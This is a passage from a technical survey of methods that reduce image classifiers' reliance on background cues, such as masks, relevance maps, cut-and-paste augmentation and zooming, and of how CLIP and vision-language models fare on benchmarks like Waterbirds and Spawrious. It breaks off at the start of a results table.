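With both parts, accuracy under background noise rose by 12 points, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Accuracy with noise on the object fell, so the network had not simply become more tolerant of noise in general. But because half the training batches had clean backgrounds, it could have learned to ignore noisy regions while still using water as a cue when the background was free of noise. Testing with the same kind of noise as in training can't rule this out, but swapping the backgrounds could.

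Noise is also a poor way to hide a large background. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, makes single pixels hard to read. Averaged over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, however, it shifts the colour by only about 0.0025, so the sea still looks blue. Heo and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression. They assumed D background features that match the label exactly and one core feature that matches it with an error of variance 1/K. After training with noise on the background features, the weight on the core feature is

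K / (K + D)

With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for 10 background features and 0.01 for 1,000. Random noise is therefore least effective when the object is small and the background fills most of the picture.

### An attempted repair on Hard ImageNet

Hard ImageNet is a demanding test for these methods because its fifteen categories have strong background cues and mostly small or off-centre objects. Moayeri and colleagues tried CoRM, with both noise and the saliency penalty, and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced data. The balanced data consisted of the 100 training pictures in each category with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest. In every case they trained only a new last layer. The table shows accuracy on intact pictures, the share of pictures that kept their label when the object's pixels were replaced with grey, and relative foreground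 sensitivity (RFS) at the weaker of two noise levels.

| Method | ResNet-50: intact | Object grey | RFS | DeiT: intact | Object grey | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.3% | 75.9% | −0.18 | 96.8% | 84.2% | −0.19 |
| CoRM | 92.9% | 76.2% | −0.08 | 96.4% | 81.0% | 0.02 |
| DFR | 94.4% | 73.5% | −0.27 | 96.7% | 81.3% | −0.20 |
| CoRM and DFR | 91.3% | 72.6% | −0.23 | 96.5% | 82.4% | −0.10 |

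For ResNet-50, combining the methods reduced accuracy on pictures with a grey object from 75.9% to 72.6%, or about 25 of the 750 test pictures. But accuracy on intact pictures fell by almost as much, from 94.3% to 91.3%. Grey-object accuracy as a share of intact accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the classifier getting worse overall.

Moayeri and colleagues report improvements on all their measures, but for ResNet-50 the combination made RFS worse. The network remained more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. DFR alone reduced accuracy on grey objects by 2.4 points with no loss on intact pictures, but CoRM alone did not reduce accuracy on grey objects. CoRM worked better on DeiT, bringing its RFS to about zero at this noise level, though RFS stayed negative under stronger noise.

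This was a weak test of CoRM because only the last layer was retrained. If the pooled features contain little information about a snorkel, masks can't help a new last layer detect it. Training the whole network with the masks would be a fairer test, but Moayeri and colleagues left that to others.

### Fine-tuning a transformer's relevance maps

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, did change the earlier layers, and needed masks for only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 ImageNet categories. They started from trained vision transformers. A relevance map, calculated from the transformer's attention values and their gradients, gives each region of a picture a value from 0 to 1 for its contribution to the answer. Fine-tuning then minimises

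loss = 0.8 × (2 × L_background + 0.3 × L_object) + 0.2 × L_class

L_background is the average squared relevance outside the object. L_object measures how far relevance on the object falls short of 1. Its weight is low so that the transformer can concentrate on a distinctive part, such as a beak. L_class rewards confidence in the transformer's current prediction, which keeps the fine-tuning from destroying its ability to classify.

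The table shows accuracy for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. The last two columns show its accuracy on the position and size tests of SI-Score, which pastes objects onto nature photographs.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Position | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 81.9% | 18.9% | 38.1% | 35.6% | 58.0% |
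| Relevance maps, human masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% | 38.6% | 61.0% |
| Relevance maps, automatic masks | 80.4% | 23.0% | 40.8% | 38.4% | 60.2% |

Across seven transformers, fine-tuning with human masks raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet. Some of the corrected mistakes clearly involved the background, such as a lemon on grass labelled "golf ball" and a porcupine near the sea labelled "sea lion". Categories without masks gained about as much on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as categories with them, so the transformers had learned something more general than where the objects were in 1,500 photographs.

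Most of the improvement came from the background term. Without it, ViT-B reached only 19.1% on ImageNet-A, while removing the object term made no difference there. But the background term can hurt accuracy when used alone, because a transformer can minimise it by giving every region zero relevance. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 66.0% when it was the only term.

The comparison with the gradient penalty is less reliable because Ross and colleagues designed the penalty for training from scratch, and Chefer and colleagues had trouble finding settings that suited transformers. The results also don't show whether small objects benefit. The size test averages over objects that fill from 1% to 100% of the picture, so the five-point gain may come mainly from larger ones. Both map terms, as written, average over the whole picture, so a snorkel that covers 1/16 of it can affect L_object by at most 1/16.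 That leaves little to counteract the pressure to reduce relevance everywhere.

### The cost and quality of masks

Drawing masks by hand is slow. For Hard ImageNet, workers first had to pass an exam with one picture from each of the fifteen categories. Moayeri and colleagues estimate that they paid those who passed $12 to $16 an hour, and they had poor outlines redrawn. Fine-tuning with only three masks per category makes hand-drawn masks affordable. Chefer and colleagues got equally good results overall with masks from TokenCut, a program that finds the main object without human labels.

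This is encouraging for typical ImageNet photographs, but small and thin objects are harder. Singla and colleagues used a network's core features to make automatic masks for nearly all of ImageNet, but not for the fifteen categories of Hard ImageNet, where the network relied most on the background. These categories include hockey pucks, skis and balance beams.

Even where automatic masks existed, they often covered only part of the object. Singla and colleagues enlarged them by 30 pixels on every side for testing. This barely changes the mask of an object that fills the frame, but a square mask 20 pixels wide becomes 80 pixels wide and covers sixteen times the area, nearly all of it background. They didn't enlarge the masks for training, so some of the noise must have fallen on the objects. Poor masks for small and thin objects also degraded the outline cut-outs of Fatima and colleagues.

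### Separating an object from its usual companion

Instead of masks, some methods use the network's own class activation maps, which show how much evidence each cell of the final grid gives for a category. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, applied them to photographs with several labels each, such as "ski" and "person". The training set had 2,180 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 of skis alone. To find such pairs, they calculated a ratio for each pair of categories. For skis and people, this was the network's average confidence in "ski" when a person was present divided by its average confidence when nobody was. They selected the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

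For a picture with both objects, the method multiplies the two maps cell by cell and adds up the results. Adding this sum to the loss discourages the network from using the same region for both labels. But the network could also reduce the overlap by moving both maps to arbitrary places. A second term therefore penalises differences from the maps of an ordinary network:

loss = classification penalty + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × distance from the original maps

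This second term limits what the method can correct. If the ordinary network relied on the skier to recognise skis, its map for "ski" is already wrong, and the new network is penalised for departing from it. The cells are also coarse, so a ski and the boot on top of it may fall in the same cell.

Singh and colleagues also proposed a method without maps, which divides the 2,048 features before the last layer into two halves. When skis appear without a person, training replaces the second half with its recent average, so the network has to recognise the skis from the first half. These rare pictures also get extra weight, √(2,180/29) = 8.7 for skis.

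Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt both methods from the description. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if the network ranks every picture containing an object above every picture without it. The first figure in each cell is from *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* and the second from the reproduction.

| Method | Object without its usual companion | Object with it |
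|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 / 23.9 | 66.2 / 65.0 |
| Less overlap between maps | 26.4 / 26.9 | 64.9 / 64.2 |
| Divided features | 28.8 / 28.1 | 66.0 / 64.8 |
| Ten times the weight for rare pictures | 30.4 / 28.5 | 60.8 / 60.0 |

Simple reweighting helped most when the companion was absent, but it lowered scores by about five points when the companion was present. Dividing the features gave nearly the same benefit with almost no such loss. However, Kim and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared without the extra weight for rare pictures, so the method still depends on having such pictures. It also did no better than ordinary training in their tests on animal attributes.

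The map method was sensitive to its settings. With the original value of λ₂, the maps shrank to small spots away from the objects, and the score without the companion was 24.6. Making λ₂ ten times as large raised the score to the 26.9 in the table. Each pass through the data took about a third longer than in ordinary training. Very small objects, such as a microwave seen from far away, remained a common failure case for the divided features.

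### Borrowing maps for rare categories

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method of this kind, for categories with fewer than 100 training pictures. If all the speedboats in a small set are on open sea, the network can easily learn to recognise the sea instead of the boat. Common categories appear in more varied surroundings, so their class activation maps (CAMs) should stay closer to the object.

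For each picture of a rare category, the method finds the common categories that the network considers most likely and computes their maps. It averages these maps, giving more weight to those that are smooth and concentrated in a small area. Training then pulls the map for the correct category towards this average by adding

β × (100/n) × (squared distance between the two maps)

to the loss, where n is the number of training pictures in the rare category and β sets the overall strength. A category with five pictures thus gets a pull 20 times as strong as one with 100. The method starts late in training, when the maps for common categories have become more reliable.

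Wan and colleagues added the method to five existing ones on a version of ImageNet with very unequal category sizes. When they trained networks from scratch, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points on categories with fewer than 20 pictures, and by 0.2 to 1.3 points overall. In one comparison, averaging with weights based on both smoothness and concentration raised overall accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, but using either one alone lowered it.

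It is less certain that the gains come from reduced use of the background. Wan and colleagues measure reliance on shortcuts from the maps themselves, and their proof shows that a map pulled towards a better one will place less of its evidence on the background, but not that the network's answers depend less on the background. The borrowed maps may also be wrong. If the sea makes "sea lion" the most likely common category for a speedboat, the map for "sea lion" may highlight the sea.

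The accuracy tests can't settle the question either. They rest on the assumption that pictures within each category follow the same distribution in training and testing. If speedboats are usually at sea in the training pictures, they are usually at sea in the test pictures too, so a network that relied on the sea would still score well.

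## Remedies that change the background, size and position in training images

Software can also use a mask to make new training pictures. If it cuts a snorkel out of a photograph and pastes it onto pictures of kitchens, deserts and streets, the background no longer predicts the label, so using the background doesn't help a network classify the pictures. Balancing the groups has the same effect but, unlike pasting, needs some real pictures of waterbirds on land. Pasting can also vary the object's size and position.

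### Cutting, filling and pasting

Nauen and colleagues built ForAug to do this for all of ImageNet. It prepares the parts once, before training:

1. Grounded SAM, a segmentation program that takes text instructions, searches each photograph for the labelled object. The instruction adds a more general term (for a sorrel, "a type of horse") because rare names give worse results. Repeating the search with broader terms gives up to three candidate masks.
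2. ForAug cuts out the object under each mask, and an inpainting model fills the hole.
3. A score selects one mask for each photograph. It is high if six trained classifiers recognise the cut-out on plain grey but can't tell the category from the filled background, and it is lower for very large masks.

For ImageNet, this takes just under 30 hours on one machine with several GPUs, about twice the cost of training ViT-B once. Later training runs can reuse the parts. During training, ForAug then makes a new picture from each object on every pass through the data:

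1. It picks a random filled background from any category.
2. It picks a size for the object.
3. It picks a position, with every position equally likely.
4. It pastes the object with slightly blurred edges, then applies the usual random crops and colour changes.

The size depends on two numbers: the share of its own photograph that the object covered (a), and the share of the background picture that the removed object covered (b). The object's new share of the picture is a random value between

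0.7 × (the smaller of a and b) and 1.3 × (the larger of a and b)

For example, a snorkel that covered 6% of its original photograph might be pasted onto a background where a dog covered 50%. The snorkel can then cover about 4% to 65% of the new image. The dog can shrink below 5% only if it is pasted onto a background whose original object covered less than about 7%. Small objects remain fairly rare in training because the sizes still come from ImageNet.

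### Why pasting alone is not enough

Simple pasting greatly lowers accuracy. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, as Nauen and colleagues added the parts of ForAug one by one.

| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.1% |
| Objects pasted onto unaltered photographs | 31.6% |
| The same, with more varied object sizes | 43.0% |
| The same, with the old objects removed from the backgrounds | 68.7% |
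| The same, with ordinary photographs mixed in | 81.2% |

When ForAug pastes an object onto a background that still contains its own object, a picture labelled "dog" may also show a large cat. Removing the original objects from the backgrounds raised accuracy by 26 points, but the network still did worse than one trained on ordinary photographs until its training also included some of those photographs. ForAug uses few ordinary photographs early in training and more later. Blurring the edges of the pasted objects and discarding backgrounds that were mostly inpainted brought the final accuracy to 81.4%.

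The gain in accuracy depends on the rest of the training recipe. With only basic crops, flips and colour changes, ForAug raised ViT-B from 69.5% to 75.5%. The much stronger DeiT recipe includes mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. With this recipe, ViT-B stayed at 81.9% when ForAug was added, but the larger ViT-L rose from 79.3% to 82.4%. ResNet-50 gained only half a point. The benefits were larger on unfamiliar pictures, and ViT-B gained 16 points on ImageNet-A. After further training to tell aircraft models apart, ViT-B scored 79.0% with ForAug, compared with 71.7% without it.

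### How much bias remains

In an earlier version of the paper, ForAug raised background robustness from between 0.70 and 0.79 to about 1.00, the value at which changing the background does not affect accuracy. But the same cut-and-paste procedure produced both the training and test images, which gives ForAug an advantage. The latest version reports that the accuracy gap also narrowed on ImageNet-9 and on CounterAnimal, a set of animal images with common and uncommon backgrounds.

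Hard-Spurious-ImageNet is a more independent test of ForAug because it pastes rectangular boxes instead of outlined objects. The table shows accuracy on objects in the corner of a random background, first without ForAug and then with it.

| Network | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.4% / 17.6% | 25.5% / 43.2% | 51.1% / 64.9% |
| ViT-L | 9.7% / 24.1% | 16.3% / 42.7% | 32.5% / 60.3% |
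| DeiT-S | 9.9% / 12.1% | 34.3% / 37.9% | 59.4% / 61.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.0% / 17.6% | 38.1% / 43.7% | 56.9% / 61.7% |

ForAug helped every network at every object size, but accuracy still depended heavily on the background. When ViT-B was trained without ForAug, its accuracy on centred 112-pixel objects against random backgrounds was 72% of its accuracy on the same objects against their own backgrounds. Training with ForAug raised this to 87%. For 56-pixel objects, ForAug raised it from 37% to 53%, so ViT-B still lost almost half of its accuracy when these objects were moved to random backgrounds.

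Object size also remained important with ForAug. For centred objects on their own backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy at 56 pixels was about 66% of its accuracy at 112 pixels without ForAug, and about 70% with it. For 56-pixel objects in corners on random backgrounds, accuracy with ForAug was 17.6%. Fatima and colleagues reached 54.5% by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images made in the same way as the test images, which gave their network an advantage.

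To measure centre bias, Nauen and colleagues divided the frame into nine cells and tested each network with the object in each cell:

centre bias = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the central cell)

ForAug reduced centre bias from 24.0% to 16.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 15.6% for ViT-L, but left it almost unchanged for DeiT-S (18.9% and 19.5%). The remaining bias is surprising because ForAug places objects evenly over the frame. It possibly remains because the share of ordinary photographs rises during training, so the network finishes training on pictures whose objects are mostly central. The researchers compared how mixing schedules affect accuracy, but not how they affect centre bias.

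The networks trained without ForAug also did slightly better with objects on the right than on the left, even though training flipped images at random. Results from one corner may therefore not hold for the others.

Placing objects evenly across the image doesn't harm performance on ordinary pictures. On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 categories, ViT-S scored 68.9% with ordinary training and 72.3% with evenly placed objects. Concentrating the objects near the centre or border gave 71.3% to 71.5%.

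### Learning to find the object from 287 pictures

General segmentation programs may fail on industrial or scientific images that look nothing like their training data. Roder and Schweighofer therefore designed AutoBackSwap to train a small detector for each dataset:

1. A person divides a few hundred training pictures into grids of 16 by 16 patches and marks the patches that contain part of the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
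2. A small convolutional network learns from these grids to estimate the probability that a patch contains the object.
3. The detector processes every training picture. Only patches with a high probability go into the cut-out, and only patches with a low probability stay in the background. Uncertain patches go into neither, which keeps water out of the cut-out and feathers out of the background.
4. An inpainting model, AOT-GAN, fills the holes in the backgrounds.
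5. For each training step, the program draws cut-outs at random, rotates, resizes and shifts them, and pastes them onto random backgrounds. The classifier then trains in the ordinary way, with the label of the cut-out.

Ideally, each type of bird would appear equally often on water and on land. AutoBackSwap has no labels showing which backgrounds contain water, so it picks one of the two bird labels at random and takes a background from a picture with that label. This relies on the same correlation that causes the problem, since half the chosen backgrounds will show water if every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Drawing from all the backgrounds regardless of label works nearly as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% instead of 92.2% when there are no minority pictures.

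### An earlier method that also removes the object

In 2021, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, had already proposed training on two altered copies of each picture. One copy keeps the object and changes the background. The other removes the object and keeps the background, and training penalises the network for still giving the original label y:

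loss = ℓ(original, y) + ℓ(changed background, y) − log(1 − p(y | object removed))

Here p(y | object removed) is the network's probability for the original label when the object is missing. The last term is 3.0 if the network assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on an image of empty water, and 0.05 if it assigns a probability of 0.05.

On Waterbirds pictures where the background conflicts with the bird, ordinary training reached 76.1% accuracy. Replacing backgrounds with noise raised this to 80.7%, removing the bird to 85.6%, and doing both to 89.6%. Adding a penalty on the gradient outside the bird raised it to 90.6%. On pictures with matching backgrounds, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

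With only two categories, the penalty on pictures without an object may teach the network a new shortcut. "Not a waterbird" then means "landbird", so the network could learn to answer "landbird" for empty water. This reversed cue would explain why the penalty helped on conflicting backgrounds and hurt on matching ones, though Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also tried training the network to give every category the same probability when the object was missing. This would avoid the reversed cue, but it did not remove the original correlation well.

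The best way to fill the hole also varied. Tiling it with a piece of the surrounding background lowered accuracy on the random backgrounds of ImageNet-9 from 51.5% to 46.5%. But on photos from automatic wildlife cameras, tiling combined with the gradient penalty gave the best result at new locations, raising AUC from 0.70 to 0.74. Either kind of altered copy, used alone, raised AUC there by less than 0.02. The wildlife photos are the most realistic of the three tests because nobody pasted the animals into the scenes, and the gains on them were much smaller than on Waterbirds.

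### Results without counterexamples

Roder and Schweighofer compared the two methods on three datasets, using AOT-GAN for inpainting in both. They gave Chang and colleagues' method detailed masks for all the training images, and AutoBackSwap coarse grids for a few hundred. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Test | ERM | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with minority pictures | 74.9% | 85.7% | 93.0% |
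| Waterbirds, without them | 33.4% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

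On Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap lost less than a point when the researchers left all 240 minority pictures out of training, whereas Group DRO and DFR scored below ordinary training. With a vision transformer and no minority pictures, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8% and Chang and colleagues' method only 45.5%. But Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because its test pictures are themselves birds pasted onto scenes. The result shows that AutoBackSwap can train without minority pictures, but the researchers still used them to tune it for worst-group accuracy, so we don't know from this result whether a developer could tune it without them.

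On Spawrious, whose dogs and backgrounds come from an image generator, the two methods perform similarly. AutoBackSwap does better in four of the six tests and worse in two, but several of the differences are within the variation between runs. Both methods do far better than ordinary training on the medium and hard many-to-many tests.

Roder and Schweighofer also used an image generator to make Spurious Vehicles, a set of 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. As in the many-to-many tests of Spawrious, two pairs of categories swap settings between training and test. A network that relies on the setting always picks a category from the wrong pair, which is how ordinary training can score 9.5% when random guessing would score 25%. DFR reached 9.2% and Group DRO 4.8%. AutoBackSwap scored 87.2% with its own detector and 90.1%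 with full segmentation masks, so the detector's coarse masks lowered its accuracy only slightly.

### How good the masks and backgrounds must be

The number of patches matters most for small objects. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 16 by 16 grid has patches 14 pixels wide, so a 56-pixel snorkel covers about 16 of them. On a 4 by 4 grid, the snorkel fills one patch. On Waterbirds without minority pictures, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 grids lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, however many pictures the person had marked. Grids finer than 16 by 16 gave modest gains if the person had marked enough pictures.

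Masks that are too large reduce accuracy much less than masks that are too small. Roder and Schweighofer found that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when they counted a patch as part of the bird if it contained even one pixel of the bird, but fell sharply when they counted only patches the bird filled completely. Nauen and colleagues found the same pattern when they enlarged and shrank ForAug's masks. A mask that is too small can leave the beak or feet in the background, which may then be placed behind a bird with the other label. Thin objects are especially at risk because a part such as a snorkel's tube may not fill any patch completely.

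A large mask also captures any cue close to the object, and the cue then moves with the object to each new background. In a photo of an angler holding a tench, for example, the cut-out could include the angler's fingers, which would remain a reliable cue for the tench. Neither method can correct for a cue that overlaps the object. Snorkels are also one of the four ImageNet categories where ForAug's masks agree least with boxes drawn by people.

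The quality of the inpainting matters less. Replacing the AOT-GAN inpainting model with shuffled pixels or the background's average colour lowered AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Plain grey and random noise did worst. The 26-point gain from filled backgrounds in ForAug is consistent with this, because it came from removing the old object, not from making the filled area look realistic. A developer without a suitable inpainting model could therefore still use these methods.

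### When general augmentation backfires

Changing training images at random, without regard to where the object is, can worsen the problem. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained with a plain recipe to one trained with a stronger recipe that included mixup, CutMix, random erasing (covering a random rectangle) and AutoAugment (a learned set of colour and shape changes). The stronger recipe raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.1% to 80.3%. The table shows the results on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, with the plain recipe first.

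| Width of object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.6% / 49.1% | 32.5% / 38.5% | 8.7% / 13.2% | 7.0% / 4.5% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% / 65.7% | 52.5% / 58.5% | 28.4% / 33.3% | 27.4% / 20.0% |
| 112 pixels | 65.9% / 72.9% | 64.2% / 68.2% | 46.6% / 45.1% | 46.6% / 36.4% |

The stronger recipe improved accuracy on familiar backgrounds but lowered it for corner objects on random backgrounds, at every object size. Moving a 112-pixel object from the centre of a random background to the corner lowered accuracy by nearly nine points with the stronger recipe but made no difference with the plain one.

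Fatima and colleagues suggest that standard augmentation ignores spurious features and may highlight them. They did not test this, and because they compared two complete training recipes, their results can't show which component caused the harm. CutMix is a plausible cause because its training images look much like the test images. It teaches the network to assign a quarter of the label to a pasted rectangle that covers a quarter of the image, and three-quarters to the rest. A network that has learned this would favour the background in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, but this doesn't explain the difference between centre and corner. Training the same network with each component left out in turn would help identify the cause.

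Roder and Schweighofer also found that adding mixup, CutMix and random colour changes to ordinary training lowered ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy. It fell from 33.4% to 15.9% on Waterbirds without minority pictures, and from 89.1% to 31.6% on the easy one-to-one test of Spawrious. For Waterbirds, they ruled out the possibility that the task had become too hard to learn, because accuracy on the validation pictures was about the same with and without the extra augmentation. They suspect that the augmentation strengthens the network's preference for the background, but left this for future work.

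But strong augmentation isn't always harmful. In Nauen and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B and DeiT-B are the same transformer trained with different recipes, and DeiT-B's recipe uses stronger augmentation. Without ForAug, DeiT-B scored 60.0% on 112-pixel objects placed in a corner against random backgrounds, compared with 45.5% for ViT-B. A developer can't predict a recipe's effect from the strength of its augmentation, and higher accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show that the network relies less on the background.

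### Zooming in at test time

An alternative to training the network on small objects is to enlarge the object before classifying the picture. To test how much this could help, Taesiri and colleagues used the same 324 crops per photograph as in their study of centre bias, nine at each of 36 sizes. They counted a photograph as correct if the network classified any of its crops correctly, so the score assumes the ideal zoom was chosen for each photograph.

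ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's original labels rose from 75.8% with the standard crop to 96.8% with the ideal zoom. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. Having many attempts explains only part of the gain, since 324 different random guesses among 1,000 categories would include the right one 32.4% of the time. With only the 36 most useful zooms, ResNet-50 still reached 94.5%, compared with 3.6% for random guesses. Zooming in helped more often than zooming out, as about 7.6% of the photographs were classified correctly only when enlarged and 0.4% only when reduced.

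Taesiri and colleagues conclude that much of the progress in image classification may have come from learning where to look rather than from better features. The results are consistent with this, but a correct answer on the best crop doesn't prove that the network recognised the object. A photograph counts as correct if the network gives the right label for any of its 324 crops, even if the label is "snorkel" and the crop shows only water.

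Some pictures remain difficult at any zoom. The researchers collected 10,980 that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, got wrong in all 324 versions, and named the set ImageNet-Hard. ResNet-50 scored 14.7% on it with the standard crop. The best network they tested, which takes pictures 800 pixels wide, scored 39.0%. About one label in seven is probably wrong, and many pictures show objects in unusual forms or poses, so a low score on ImageNet-Hard is weak evidence that a network classifies small objects poorly.

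The main difficulty is that choosing the ideal zoom for an image requires knowing its correct label. Always enlarging the centre helps the ImageNet-trained networks a little on average, but cuts off objects near the edge. It doesn't help CLIP, which seems to need some background around the object.

An alternative is MEMO, an existing method that makes 16 altered copies of a test picture, adjusts the network until its average prediction over the copies is more confident, and then classifies the original picture. Taesiri and colleagues used random crops as the copies. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 77.5%, a small part of the 21 points that an ideal zoom could add. MEMO with its usual mix of alterations reached 77.3%, so using only crops made little difference.

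Confidence is also unreliable when a network relies on the background. If an object in the water is small and near the edge of the image, many random crops will contain only water. A network that associates water with snorkels will confidently label those crops "snorkel", and MEMO will increase that confidence, even when the object is a beach ball. Finding the object first would avoid this, but Roder and Schweighofer decided against removing the background at test time because every prediction would then need a reliable mask and more computation.

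## How large pretrained and vision-language models fare

The remedies described so far train a classifier, or retrain part of one, on labelled pictures for a particular task. Many developers now instead use a large model pretrained on pictures and text from the web. Such a model has not trained on Waterbirds, so it can't have learned the correlation that Sagawa and colleagues built into that dataset, but it may have learned a similar one from ordinary photographs of ducks.

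### Classifying without task-specific training

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's embedding is closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a developer writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a snorkel", and CLIP picks the one that fits best:

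answer = the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture

A vision-language model can classify an image by choosing the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is zero-shot classification, because it uses no labelled examples of the task. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

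A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words. Its image encoder turns the picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) note in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* that most of these models take their visual features from CLIP, so they may share its shortcuts.

Training on more pictures could weaken a shortcut, because the web also shows snorkels away from water, in shops and on beds. But people post pictures of polar bears on snow for the same reasons that ImageNet's photographers took them. A collection a thousand times as large has the same share of counterexamples if people's habits in taking and posting pictures are the same. Captions also often mention the setting, so training on them rewards a model for encoding it.

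*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning from captions doesn't prevent shortcuts in a simplified, linear version of CLIP. Suppose the core feature has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the spurious feature has a strength of 2 and hardly varies. The paper's formulas then give an accuracy of at least 99% when the two features agree, but at most 31% when they conflict. The proof assumes that the features agree in almost all the training data, and they probably agree less often in data from the web.

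Researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on nine kinds of object whose background colour matched the category 80% of the time. Training with captions made the models no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the colour.

### Waterbirds and dogs

Roder and Schweighofer tested three pretrained models on Waterbirds and the Spawrious dog images. The first was a large version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. The second, SAM 3, marks the regions of an image that match a text prompt, and they took the category with the largest marked area as its answer. The third was Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which they prompted to ignore the background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

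| Test | CLIP | SAM 3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.5% | 38.0% | 70.6% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 79.6% | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 90.3% | 51.4% | 85.7% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 79.6% | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, easy | 92.4% | 59.7% | 85.7% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, medium | 87.2% | 51.2% | 81.8% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 79.9% | 64.0% | 73.8% |

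On Waterbirds, all three did worse than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, which scored 74.9%. CLIP's overall accuracy was 60.0%, not far above the 50% that a classifier would get from the background alone. But on Spawrious, CLIP and Qwen3-VL both beat every trained method in three of the six tests.

Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the models do well on Spawrious because their pretraining data include many dogs, and because dog breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds. This is plausible, since people photograph corgis almost anywhere but ducks mostly on water. But Roder and Schweighofer didn't measure these links in the pretraining data. The wording of the labels may also matter. "Corgi" is a common word with one meaning, whereas "landbird" is rare and "waterbird" contains "water", so CLIP may score "waterbird" as similar to any picture of a lake. Qwen3-VL's performance dropped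 significantly without the instruction to ignore the background, perhaps because the instruction made clear that the question was about the species.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) had earlier reported a much better result for OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. That model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Its worst-group accuracy of 70.1% was more than twice the newer model's 31.5%, even though the newer model had five times as much training data. The background clearly affected both models, but the size of the effect depends so much on the model and the set-up that neither figure is a good estimate for CLIP in general. Asking for the species and then sorting the answers into waterbirds and landbirds would at least remove the word "water"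 from the question.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on unedited photographs. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where accuracy was highest formed the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was lowest formed the "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

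The table shows results for some of the models tested, all choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The first row shows the model used to select the photographs.

| Model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
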